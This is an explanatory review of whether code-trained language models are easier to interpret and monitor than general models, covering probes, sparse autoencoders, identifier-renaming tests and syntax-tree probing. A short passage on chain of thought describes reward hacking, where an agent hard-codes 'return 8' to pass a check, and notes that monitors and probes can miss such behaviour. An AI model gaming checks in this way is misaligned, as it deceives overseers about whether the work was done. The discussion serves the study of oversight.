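# Are AI models trained on code easier to interpret and monitor than general models?

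## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. General models, which include most of those in wide use, learn from a broad mix of web pages, books and code. A code model learns only or mainly from code, or starts as a general model and then gets a lot more training on code. Both kinds now work as coding agents, which read and edit a project's files, run commands and react to the results over many steps, often with nobody watching each step.

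Developers do not write the rules that an AI model ends up following. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Anyone who wants to rely on a model therefore has two separate problems, interpreting it and monitoring it. Interpretability is how far people can explain a model's outputs by what happens inside it. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its actions, the reasoning text it writes or the numbers it computes along the way. The claim is that models trained on code are easier both to interpret and to monitor than general models.

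### Why code might make a difference

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand*, define code as any formal language that machines can execute and people can read, which excludes the binary instructions a processor runs. Such a language has a fixed grammar. Any Python file that parses has only one structure, whereas the English phrase "old men and women" has two, depending on whether "old" describes the women. A programming language's rules also define what each statement does.

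Code is practical for researchers to study because it can be labeled automatically. To test whether a model represents the grammar of English sentences, someone has to label thousands of sentences by hand and settle the doubtful cases. Python's built-in parser can label any number of files with almost no effort, and the interpreter (the program that runs Python code) can just as easily report the value of every variable at every step.

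But the labels cover only what the grammar and the language definition specify. No parser can determine whether a function does what its user wanted, or whether its author hid a back door in it, which are the things an overseer most wants to know. Another weak point in the argument is that the training objective doesn't require a model to use the grammar. Yang and colleagues point out that developers train models on code with the same objective as on ordinary text, which is to raise the probability of each next token (a short piece of text) given the ones before it. Where variable names and common coding habits are enough to guess the next token, a model can rely on those instead. Whether the structure of code carries over into the structure of the model is therefore an empirical question.

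### Four readings of the claim

"Code models are easier to understand" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is regularly taken as evidence for another.

| Reading | What it asserts | What one has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Input reading | Any model is easier to interpret while it processes code than while it processes ordinary text | One model on two kinds of input |
| Code-only reading | A model trained only on code is easier to interpret than a general model | Two models of the same design and size, trained on different data |
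| Specialisation reading | Further training on code makes a general model easier to interpret | One model before and after that training |
| Agent reading | An agent is easier to monitor when its work is code | Agents on coding tasks and on other tasks, with the same observer |

Each result in the later sections comes with the name of the reading it bears on.

Suppose a researcher can work out the type of every variable from a code model's internal numbers, with few errors. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't by itself support any of the four readings. To support the specialisation reading, the researcher would also have to run the test on the general model from which the code model came. To support the input reading, they would have to try the same method on a property of English that is about as hard to recover. The result is even further from supporting the agent reading, because how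 easy a model is to monitor can depend on whether logs capture what it does, such as the commands it runs, regardless of how well anyone understands its internals.

A fair test of the code-only reading needs models that differ only in their data. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) trained models on mixtures ranging from no code to 90% code, using two designs. The first held the total amount of data fixed, so each token of code replaced a token of ordinary language, and the 90% model saw only a tenth as much language data as the model with no code. The second held the language data fixed and added code on top. This ruled out a lack of language data as the reason a model did badly, but the models with more code also had more total data and more computation. The study measured task performance, not interpretability, but a comparison of interpretability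 would face the same choice between designs.

An example from the same literature shows how much the controls matter. Yang and colleagues cite results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where prompting models to reason step by step raised accuracy from 6.4% to 12.4% for a GPT-3 version without code training, and from 15.6% to 46.9% for a version with it. Yet in a study of small models trained with and without code, the gap in accuracy was under 3%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models' small size may explain this. OpenAI's versions may also have differed in more than code.

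Meta's Code Llama is close to an ideal subject for testing the specialisation reading. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) describes training the finished general model Llama 2 on 500 billion more tokens (a trillion for the largest size), of which 85% were code, 8% text about code and 7% ordinary text. The design and tokenizer stayed the same, apart from four markers added to the tokenizer. But half a trillion more tokens of any text would change a model, and the comparison lacks a control version of Llama 2 trained on the same amount of extra ordinary text. Comparing Code Llama with a later general model such as Llama 3.1 is even less controlled, because it mixes the effect of code with that of a newer base model.

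### What a program contains

The following Python function adds up the prices that lie below a limit.

```python
def total(prices, limit):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p < limit:
            s = s + p
    return s
```

A parser turns this text into a syntax tree, the nested structure of the program:

```
function total
├─ parameters: prices, limit
├─ assign 0 to s
├─ for each p in prices
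│  └─ if p < limit
│     └─ assign s + p to s
└─ return s
```

The tree records that the addition is inside the `if`, which is inside the loop, and that `return s` is outside both. Indenting that last line by eight more spaces would move it into the `if`, and the function would then stop at the first price below the limit.

The names `total`, `prices`, `limit`, `s` and `p` are identifiers, chosen by the programmer. They have no meaning in Python, so renaming `prices` to `x7` throughout would not change the function's behavior, but it would deprive a human reader, and possibly a model, of a useful hint.

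Data flow is the path that values take through the program. The `s` in the last line holds either the 0 from the second line or the result of the latest addition, which depends on `p` and therefore on `prices`. The value of `limit` affects only whether the addition happens and is never part of the sum.

Program semantics is what a program does when it runs. The function returns 8 when called with the prices 3, 8 and 5 and a limit of 6. The size of a change in syntax doesn't determine its effect on semantics. Changing `<` to `<=` keeps the tree's shape, but with a limit of 5 the same prices now give 8 instead of 3. Replacing the whole body with `return sum(p for p in prices if p < limit)` changes the tree considerably but leaves the results the same. So a model could represent the full tree and still get the behaviour wrong.

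Static analysis checks such properties without running the program. For instance, a tool can establish that `s` always has a value by the time the function returns it. Running the function shows with certainty what it did, but only for the inputs someone tried.

### What a transformer contains

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes a small example, a code-completion model built by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. The model has 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

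A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which in Mellum has 49,152 entries. Token boundaries may not match the grammar of the programming language. A common name may be a single token, while a rare one is split into several. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (OpenAI, 2021) reports that GPT-3's tokenizer was not very effective for code, and that an adapted one represented the same code with about 30% fewer tokens.

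Mellum turns each token into a list of 3,072 numbers and passes the lists through 30 layers, each of which adjusts them. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. Each layer has two parts. The first consists of 24 attention heads, which move information between positions. For each token, a head gives every earlier token a weight and adds in a weighted mix of their contents. At the last `s` of the function above, a head could fetch information from the line that set `s` to 0. The second part works on each position separately and consists of 8,256 neurons, units that each compute a single number. Mellum has about 248,000 neurons in all. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

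Some neurons can be interpreted individually. Barez and colleagues recount how, in 2015 and 2016, researchers inspected single neurons in an older kind of network and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that stands for one property of the input or output. A space of 3,072 dimensions can hold only 3,072 directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If few features are active at any moment, a network can therefore store far more features than it has neurons with only a little interference, and each neuron takes part in many features.

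The most interesting argument for the code-only reading is based on superposition. A model trained only on code may have fewer features to represent, so it may store them with less overlap. This is a conjecture, and the difference could be small because real code is full of library names, error messages and English comments.

Researchers have several tools for finding out what the activations contain.

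A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from them. The researcher runs many programs through the model, records the activation list $x$ at each token, takes the correct label from the parser (say, whether the token is a loop variable) and fits the weights $W$ and $b$ in

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx + b),$$

where $\hat{y}$ gives a probability for each label. The score that counts comes from programs the probe has not seen. It means little without the base rate, the share of cases that have the property before any test: if one token in ten is a loop variable, a probe that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. And a good score shows that the information is present, which is weaker than showing that the model uses it. Probing produced a rich catalogue of such findings between 2016 and 2019, by the account of Barez and colleagues, who add that researchers still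 need to consider carefully what the presence of information entitles them to conclude.

With a probe, the researcher must decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such decision. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation list as a few active features out of many. In a common version it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d,$$

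where $f$ is much longer than $x$ and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$: the first term punishes a poor reconstruction of $x$, the second punishes the use of many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The features come out without names. Someone has to look at the texts on which a feature is active and propose a description, which may be wrong. The idea goes back to work on sparse coding in the 1990s, and by mid-2024 researchers had applied it to models with billions of parameters.

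A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out one behaviour, such as choosing `s` after `return`. To test a proposed circuit, researchers use ablation: they switch a component off, or fix its output at zero or at its average, and see what changes. If the model no longer picks the right variable, the component mattered. Ablation can be misleading, because an output of exactly zero may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, and other components may compensate for the missing one. The standard for all such explanations is faithfulness, which means describing the computation the model performs.

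The last term is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer or between its actions. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of Mellum's successor, one that answers directly and one that writes out its reasoning first. A chain of thought is the most convenient thing to monitor because anyone can read it, but faithfulness is a problem here too, since the written reasons need not be what produced the answer. One use of monitoring is to catch reward hacking, where a model satisfies the test without doing the intended task. For example, an agent asked to write `total` so that it passes a check expecting 8 could write `return 8`. An observer might notice this in the edited file, in the chain of thought or, with a suitable probe, in the activations.

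### What code models are in late 2026

Some code models, including early ones, were trained on natural language as well as code. *CodeBERT* (2020) describes an early model trained on 2.1 million functions paired with their English documentation and 6.4 million functions without documentation. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) lists two models trained only on code from GitHub, CodeParrot and CodeT5, alongside others trained on a mix of code and ordinary text. According to *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024), the DeepSeek-Coder models were trained on 87% code and 13% English and Chinese text.

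The alternative was to start from a general model. OpenAI's first Codex, from 2021, was a set of GPT models trained further on Python files from public GitHub repositories. To the researchers' surprise, starting from a trained language model gave no better results than starting from scratch, although training converged faster. Two years later, Rozière and colleagues found that Code Llama, which began from Llama 2, outperformed the same architecture trained only on code with the same training budget. The two findings are compatible, since faster convergence helps most when the training budget is fixed. They also suggest that code-only training became less common because a company that already had a general model would waste its earlier training by starting again.

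JetBrains' Mellum models show the shift within one firm. JetBrains trained the 2025 model from scratch almost exclusively on code, adding Wikipedia so that the model could complete comments and text strings. It describes Mellum 2, from May 2026, as a general-purpose model specialised in software engineering. The share of code in that model's training data rose from 23% to 42% and then 59% over three phases, averaging about a third of the 10.6 trillion tokens. *Mellum2.1 Gets to Work* (2026) describes the next version, which keeps the design and adds a large amount of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), with tasks in mathematics and science as well as programming.

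OpenAI has twice dropped its separate coding models. It shut down the first Codex in 2023 and revived the name in May 2025 for a model built on o3, then its general reasoning model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5*. GPT-5-Codex followed that September. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes it as a version of GPT-5 trained by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. The last separate Codex model, GPT-5.3-Codex, came out in February 2026 and was already becoming more general. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as combining the previous Codex model's coding ability with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.4, the company merged the coding and general models. "There's no separate coding line anymore", Romain Huet of OpenAI wrote in a statement reproduced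 by Willison (2026). Codex is now the name of a coding tool. OpenAI added its general models GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol to Codex and its other products on the day it released them, November 17, 2026, as Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

Separate coding models still appear, mostly from firms that sell programming tools. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released one in September 2026 and another on November 24. Both started from Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Kimi presents as strong in coding, knowledge work and reasoning. Even in these cases, the distinction between coding and general models is unclear. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) notes that K3 had extensive reinforcement learning for agentic coding before Cognition trained it further, and *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) attributes much of the newer model's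 gain in coding to training aimed at general intelligence and long tasks. General models also have the top scores on all five coding benchmarks in Cognition's own table, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on four and GPT-6.2 Sol first on the fifth.

The code-only reading therefore applies to research models and small completion models like the first Mellum. The specialisation reading still applies to some current models, but the versions before and after specialisation are harder to tell apart than Llama 2 and Code Llama were, because the general model has usually been trained heavily on code already. The leading coding agents are general models working on code, so the input and agent readings matter most to the people who oversee them.

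## How people read programs and whether models read them the same way

A language model learns by guessing the next token, so what it has to learn depends on how guessable the text is. Code is very guessable. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, measured this with n-gram models, which estimate the chance of a token by counting how often it follows the few tokens before it. Their measure was cross-entropy, the model's average surprise per token:

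$$H_M(s) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_M(a_i \mid a_1 \dots a_{i-1})$$

Here $a_1 \dots a_n$ are the tokens of a document $s$, and $p_M$ is the probability model $M$ gave each token. A result of 8 bits corresponds to a choice among 256 equally likely tokens, and 2 bits to a choice among four. Cross-entropy for a mixed collection of English texts fell from about 10 bits to just under 8 as the model used more context. It was far lower for ten Java projects, in some cases under 2 bits.

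Some of the regularity in Java code must come from each project's own vocabulary and habits, not just from Java's strict grammar. Hindle and colleagues trained a model on one project and tested it on the other nine, which share the same grammar. The model always predicted code from the other projects less well than unseen code from the project it was trained on.

It is harder to settle how much of code's predictability comes from grammar. Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, compared five programming languages with English, using about 17 million tokens for most of them. Measured with a small neural network, the typical Java token was about 4.3 bits less surprising than the typical English one. When they deleted keywords, operators and punctuation from the Java, and the corresponding function words and punctuation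 from the English, the gap grew to 6.6 bits. But when they gave a larger network each text's parse tree, which shows the grammatical position of every upcoming word, the gap for that network shrank from 3.4 bits to 0.9. With the tree supplied, grammar alone determined 23% of Java tokens, mostly brackets and dots, compared with 5% of English tokens.

Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019), in *Natural Software Revisited*, dispute the first of these results. After removing syntax tokens, they found that code was only slightly more predictable than English, and that English discussions on the programming site Stack Overflow were about as repetitive as code. The size of the gap evidently depends on what counts as syntax and which English texts are used. Casalnuovo and colleagues themselves found that American statutes and cooking recipes came within little more than 1 bit of Java. This matters for testing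 the input reading, on which any model is easier to interpret while it processes code. Comparing Java with novels would mix the effect of code with the effects of a narrow subject and a fixed style, so the English text in such a test should be technical prose.

### Why predictable text need not come from a simple mechanism

Cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts a text, not how easy the text is to explain, and it depends on the model as well as the text. An n-gram model has a cross-entropy of about 3.3 bits per digit on the digits of π, the same as on random digits, even though a short program can generate every digit of π.

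The opposite case matters for code, where a model can reach the same prediction in different ways. In the function `total` from the previous section, which adds up the prices below a limit, the last line is `return s`. A model could arrive at `s` by following the values through the loop. It could also copy the most recently assigned name, or rely on the common pattern of returning the variable set to zero at the top of the function. All three methods give the same token with the same confidence here, and they nearly always agree on ordinary code.

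Copying from recent text helps predict code more than it helps predict English. When Casalnuovo and colleagues gave their n-gram models a cache of recent tokens, surprise fell by about 1.2 bits for Java and 2 bits for Clojure but did not fall for English. A network trained on code may therefore predict it well using thousands of small rules about recent names and stock phrases. These rules would be harder to interpret than one general procedure for tracking values, even though code is more regular than prose.

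### What programmers rely on

People read code less linearly than prose. Casalnuovo and colleagues recount eye-tracking work in which readers of English mostly moved from left to right and top to bottom, while programmers' eyes jumped from a function call to its definition or back to a variable's declaration. Novices also did this, but less than experts.

Descriptive names help programmers understand code faster. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2017) had 72 professional C# developers look for defects in short pieces of code. Each developer saw code with single letters, abbreviations and whole words as names, and they were 19% faster on average with whole words. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, Schankin and colleagues (2018) found that 88 Java developers took about 14% less time to find a semantic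 error when names were descriptive. The advantage disappeared for syntax errors, so programmers use names mainly when they have to work out what the code is for. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) cite research on "beacons", familiar fragments from which a programmer guesses a program's purpose, and note that a false beacon can mislead the programmer at first.

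Brain imaging also suggests that reading code involves more than reading words. An early study cited by Casalnuovo and colleagues found that understanding code uses some of the same brain regions as language. Ivanova and colleagues (2020) separated the two more carefully in *Comprehension of Computer Code Relies Primarily on Domain-General Executive Brain Regions*. They scanned 24 people reading Python and 19 reading ScratchJr, a graphical language for children, and compared responses to the programs with responses to sentences describing the same problems. Code strongly activated the multiple demand system, a set of regions that also responds to arithmetic, logic and other hard tasks. The language system responded strongly to the sentences but only weakly, or not at all, to the code.

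In *Convergent Representations of Computer Programs in Human and Artificial Neural Networks*, Srikant and colleagues (2022) studied what information brain activity carries when people read Python. They could recover properties of the programs from activity in both brain systems they studied, and could also map that activity onto the internal representations of code models. This mapping is a correlation, so a brain and a network may both encode how long a program is, or whether it contains a loop, without processing the program in the same way.

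Programmers take a first guess from the names and can check it against the structure. Models can be expected to use names too, since names are usually right. For oversight, it matters how a model handles a name that disagrees with the code, because a careless or hostile author can choose misleading names.

### The renaming test

One way to test this is to rename identifiers. The procedure below mostly follows Shen and colleagues, but adds a fourth version of the program that behaves differently.

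1. Pick a question whose answer depends only on what the program does, and get the answer by running the program. For `total`, the question can be what the function returns for the prices 3, 9 and 5 and a limit of 6. The answer is 8. (With 3, 8 and 5, the answer would also be 8, but so would the highest price, and a wrong method could give the right result.)
2. Rename only what the program itself defines, and do so at every occurrence. Leave keywords, numbers, built-in functions and outside libraries alone. Skip programs that look up their own variables by name while running, since renaming would change their behaviour.
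3. Make one version with neutral names, such as `func0` and `var0`, and one with misleading names borrowed from an unrelated program.
4. Parse every renamed version and check that its syntax tree matches the original apart from the names. Then run it on the same inputs.
5. Make a further version that keeps the original names but changes the behaviour.
6. Put the same question to the model about every version, with the same instructions and settings. Comments and the question itself must not give away the old names.

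A misleading version of `total` might look like this:

```python
def count_above(scores, cutoff):
    n = 0
    for score in scores:
        if score < cutoff:
            n = n + score
    return n
```

The function still adds up the values below the limit. Someone who trusted its names would count the scores above 6 and answer 1.

| Version | Change | Correct answer | Answer that names or habit suggest |
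|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 8 | 8 |
| Neutral names | Placeholders for all local names | 8 | None |
| Misleading names | Names from a counting function | 8 | 1 |
| Changed behaviour | `s = s + p` becomes `s = p` | 5 | 8 |

The clearest sign that a model relies on names is that it answers 1 with the misleading names but not with the neutral ones. Other wrong answers to the misleading version, such as 17 (the sum of all three prices), would show only that the odd names confused it. A model that answers 8 for the first three versions and again for the fourth has passed the renaming test without following the code. It has recognised the familiar outline of a summing loop, which depends little on names.

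The test needs hundreds of programs, preferably ones the model cannot have memorised, because a single program is too little evidence. The number of tokens is hard to keep constant, because rare names take up more of them. Repeating the test with several sets of neutral names shows whether the token count affects the results.

The choice of question matters as much as the renaming. If the task is to summarise `total`, neutral names remove information the model needs, because nothing else in the function indicates that the numbers are prices. A worse summary would therefore not indicate a flaw in the model.

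### What models do when the names change

In an early experiment with encouraging results, Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023) hid a comparison operator in Java code and had a model fill it in (*Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*). They then swapped the two branches of the `if` statement, so the operator also had to change, for instance from `==` to `!=`, to keep the program's meaning. GraphCodeBERT, a small code model trained with information about data flow, filled in both versions correctly in 65% of cases. RoBERTa, a similar model trained on ordinary text, did so in 2%. Always choosing the most common operator would have scored zero, since the two versions need different operators. Replacing the local variable names with placeholders barely lowered GraphCodeBERT's score, from 65.2% to 64.6%.

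In the same year, however, *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, tested models on Python files that began by swapping two built-in functions, such as `len` and `print`, so that each name did the other's job. Anyone who reads the first line can work out how the swap changes the program's behaviour. The models still favoured code that used the names' usual meanings, and some model families grew more confident in the wrong continuation as they got larger.

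Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested larger models on whole classes, which are bundles of related functions. GPT-4o recognised one class as the game Minesweeper when it saw the original names, but without them it described updates to a grid line by line, without naming the game. Removing the names lowered its average score for summarising classes from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, with GPT-4o itself as the judge. For solutions to programming contests, where names are often single letters anyway, the change across four models ranged from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 0.7.

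The drop in the summaries was to be expected, because renaming removed information useful for writing them. Renaming also hurt predictions of a program's output, which is more surprising because names cannot affect the output. The share of correct first answers fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on the classes and from 85.4% to 71.2% on the contest solutions. Le and colleagues think names help a model retrieve patterns it has memorised, which would mean that some of what looks like step-by-step execution is recall.

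Shen and colleagues separated the effect of losing helpful names from the effect of following misleading ones. They showed models a piece of code with two descriptions, the correct one and one of the program from which the misleading names were taken. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99.0% of the time with either the original names or neutral ones, but only 76.1% of the time with misleading names. It evidently didn't need helpful names to match the code to its description, but it often chose the description that fit the misleading names over the one that fit the code.

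They also found that the effect was limited when a variable's type was clear from the surrounding code. Across 317 such Python variables, renaming changed accuracy by at most about three points in either direction, and none of the changes was statistically significant. This fits Ahmed and colleagues' finding that the code near the hidden operator was usually enough to determine the answer. A plausible reading of the three studies is that models rely more on names when following the code takes more steps, as it does when they predict the output of a whole program.

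Two studies give little support to the idea that code models rely on names less than general models do, though neither tested it directly by comparing a code model with the general model it came from. Shen and colleagues asked models to judge whether a description matched a piece of code. With misleading names, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which had further training on 6 trillion tokens, lost 17 points, while the three general models lost 20 to 23. In code completion, however, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 lost a third of its score, about as much as Llama 3 and twice as much as GPT-4o-mini. Le and colleagues tested four models, and the specialised Qwen3-Coder ranked second in how well its class summaries held up, behind the general DeepSeek V3.

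Training on program structure may make models somewhat less vulnerable to misleading names. In a search task, such names cut GraphCodeBERT's score by 51%, compared with 60% for CodeBERT, which has the same architecture but was trained without data-flow information.

All these models are more than a year older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the size of the losses may be out of date. But the problem still existed in spring 2026. In the case study *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 noticed some inverted names in readable code but carried wrong names over when it had to reconstruct deliberately obscured code.

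Most studies leave out the fourth version in the table, which keeps the names but changes the behaviour. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) show why it is needed. They used eleven "variable roles" from the psychology of programming that long predate language models. In `total`, for example, `s` is a gatherer, which accumulates values, and `limit` is a fixed value. The researchers trained probes to recognise these roles from the activations of five general models with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

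With neutral variable names, a probe's chance of scoring a variable with the role above one without it fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, to about 88%. But when an edit to the code removed the role, the probes still classified the variable as having it in 68% to 71% of cases. They scored the original above its edited copy 81% to 88% of the time, but the difference was usually too small to change the yes-or-no verdict. A classifier that used only the preceding characters of code got 75% on the same ranking, so part of the probes' success may come from surface patterns other than names. An overseer who relied on such a probe to detect that a variable no longer had its role would miss most of the changes.

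### Comparing the grounds for a prediction

Renaming identifiers tests one kind of evidence that a model might use. Another approach is to find the input tokens responsible for a single prediction and compare them with those a programmer would cite. A token can receive a lot of attention without affecting the prediction, so a model's attention weights don't reliably identify these tokens.

Palacio, Khati and colleagues (2025), in *On Explaining (Large) Language Models For Code Using Global Code-Based Explanations*, instead search for a rationale, the smallest set of earlier tokens from which the model would still make the same prediction:

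$$\hat{r} = \arg\min_{r}\,|r| \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_{w} P(w \mid r) = w_t$$

Here $r$ is a subset of the earlier tokens and $w_t$ is the token the model predicted from all of them. Trying every subset would take too long, so the method starts with no tokens and repeatedly adds the one that most raises the probability of $w_t$.

In one example, the model has just written `else`. A programmer would justify this by pointing to the matching `if`. The rationale included the word "if" twice, but both came from the English instructions, not the code. Participants in a user study found the method informative, and it made them aware that the model's grounds differed from their own. One weakness is that the rationale describes an adapted version of the model, which may differ from the original. The method has to adapt the model first because models do not normally see text with most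 of the words missing.

Models and programmers sometimes rely on the same parts of a program. In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, a person filling in the hidden operator would mainly look at the branches that follow it. GraphCodeBERT was right 82% of the time when it saw only the 50 tokens after the operator, and adding the 50 tokens before it raised that to only 85%.

Rationales explain one prediction at a time. Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models*, wanted to know which properties of code affect a model's performance in general. Their method, `do_code`, deals with a common trap. Suppose a model predicts buggy code less well than corrected code. The bugs may be responsible, or the buggy functions may simply be longer. The researcher draws a diagram of the assumed causes, including confounders such as length, and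 then estimates the effect of the bugs among functions that are alike in those respects:

$$P(y \mid do(t)) = \sum_{z} P(y \mid t, z)\,P(z)$$

In this formula, $t$ is the property of interest (buggy or corrected), $y$ is the model's performance and $z$ stands for the confounders. The last step checks the estimate, for example by replacing $t$ with a random label, which should reduce the effect to zero.

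A small GPT-2 model trained on Java at first seemed to perform very differently on buggy and corrected code, with a distance of 0.67 between the two distributions. After the adjustment, the estimated effect was −0.0002. Length was a more likely explanation, since the number of word pieces in a function had a correlation of about 0.87 with the model's prediction error. However, the method depends on the diagram being correct. When Palacio and colleagues applied it to the removal of comments, the estimates failed the final checks, which suggests that they had left out a confounder.

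The best-known finding from this work is that the models learned block tokens, such as brackets, parentheses and semicolons, better than loops, conditions or data types. This finding is easy to over-interpret, because block tokens were also the most frequent kind in all four Java datasets, and they include tokens that Casalnuovo and colleagues found the grammar often determines completely. The models also predicted block tokens poorly. The median normalised probability that GPT-2 gave to the correct block token was 0.09, the highest of ten low scores.

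Closing a bracket correctly is also weak evidence that a model grasps the program's structure. In a separate experiment on Python, Palacio and colleagues hid tokens from a BERT-type model, either every token in one grammatical category or the same number chosen at random. If the model organised code by its syntax tree, hiding a whole category should have reduced its performance more, but hiding random tokens had the larger effect.

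## Testing whether a model's activations represent program structure

A model's activations can contain information about a program even when that information doesn't affect the next token, so tests of the model's predictions can miss it. Researchers can test for it directly with probes, the small classifiers introduced earlier.

### The probing procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model tracks where a program's results come from. In the earlier function `total`, the values of `prices`, `p` and `s` end up in the returned sum, while `limit` only determines what gets added. The researcher would test whether the model's activations distinguish these two kinds of variable as follows.

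1. Run a static analysis tool over thousands of functions. It labels each variable "yes" if its value can become part of the result and "no" if it can't.
2. Feed the functions to the model and record the activations at one layer and one position per variable. Most current models read from left to right, so when the model reaches `limit` in the parameter list, it has not yet seen how the function uses it. The last occurrence is a better choice. If the tokenizer splits a name into pieces, average their activations.
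3. Train the probe on some functions and test it on others, preferably from different projects, which share fewer names.
4. Compare the score with the base rate and with a simple predictor that sees only the text, for example by counting the words in the function. Then repeat the training with control labels and with an untrained copy of the model.
5. Change the activations so that the probe's answer flips, let the model continue, and see whether its output changes to match.

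For a linear probe that answers "yes" when $w \cdot x + b$ is positive, the smallest change that exactly reverses its score is

$$x' = x - 2\,\frac{w \cdot x + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w.$$

This leaves all components orthogonal to $w$ unchanged. An equally large change in a random direction shows how strongly a disturbance alone would affect the output.

The controls in step 4 differ in strength. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, a 2026 paper on probing coding agents' activations, retrains each probe on randomly shuffled labels. Shuffling can expose leaks between the training and test data, but it is an easy check to pass because no probe can predict shuffled labels for examples it hasn't seen. Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, are stricter. They give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe that does well on these labels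 can memorise each word's label, so its score on the real labels is less trustworthy. The untrained copy shows how well a probe can do from the vocabulary and the network's design alone.

### What code makes easier

Standard tools can supply almost any number of labels for code, while labeling English requires human annotators or a parser whose mistakes then mix with the model's. *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand* (Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025) used Python's built-in tracing function to record more than 1.5 million runs of about 300,000 functions, with inputs from a language model and a random input generator.

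Code also makes it easier to separate syntax from other information. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites work showing that probes for English syntax may not properly isolate syntax. A researcher can replace every local name in a program without changing its grammar or behaviour, but can rarely replace the words of an English sentence without changing its grammar or meaning.

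Ahmed and colleagues tested for program structure without a probe, by comparing the activations for pairs of short programs. In one pair, the second program swapped the two branches of an `if` statement and reversed the comparison, so it did the same thing as the first. In the other pair, only the branches were swapped, so the programs looked more alike but did different things. The activations were closer together for the equivalent pair.

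Code has this advantage only for properties with a formal definition. Readability has no such definition, so *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (Troshin and Chirkova, 2022) had to probe for it using just 200 functions that developers had rated from 1 to 5. Good labels also make a test more reliable without making the model more transparent, so they don't by themselves support the claim that any model is easier to interpret while it processes code.

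### Recovering the syntax tree

Early probes tested for simple properties such as a program's length or branching complexity. Karmakar and Robbes (2021), in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, found that code models outperformed their baseline by less than they had expected.

Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado (2022), in *AST-Probe*, tried to recover the whole syntax tree, which they first converted into a list of numbers. They split any node with more than two branches, then recorded the height of the smallest subtree containing each pair of neighbouring tokens. The expression `a * b + c` gives 2, 1, 3, 1, and `a + b * c` gives 4, 3, 2, 1. Splitting the tokens at the largest number, then repeating this on each side, rebuilds the tree. The 3 separates `a * b` from `+ c` in the first expression, and the 4 separates `a` from the rest in the second. Further lists record the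 type of each node.

The probe predicts these numbers from distances between activations. It uses a matrix $B$ to reduce each token's 768 activations $h_i$ to 128 numbers, and then computes

$$\hat{d}_i = \lVert B h_{i-1} - B h_i \rVert^2.$$

The order of the distances is enough to rebuild the tree, so their exact values don't have to be right. For each of three languages, the researchers trained the probe on 20,000 code samples labelled by the parser tree-sitter. They scored the rebuilt trees with F1, which combines the share of predicted nodes that are correct with the share of true nodes found. A node counted as correct only if its type, first token and last token all matched.

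| Model | Training | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT's token embeddings alone | No context | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| CodeBERT with random layers | Layers untrained | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary text | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| CodeBERT | Code and its documentation | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GraphCodeBERT | The same, plus data flow | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

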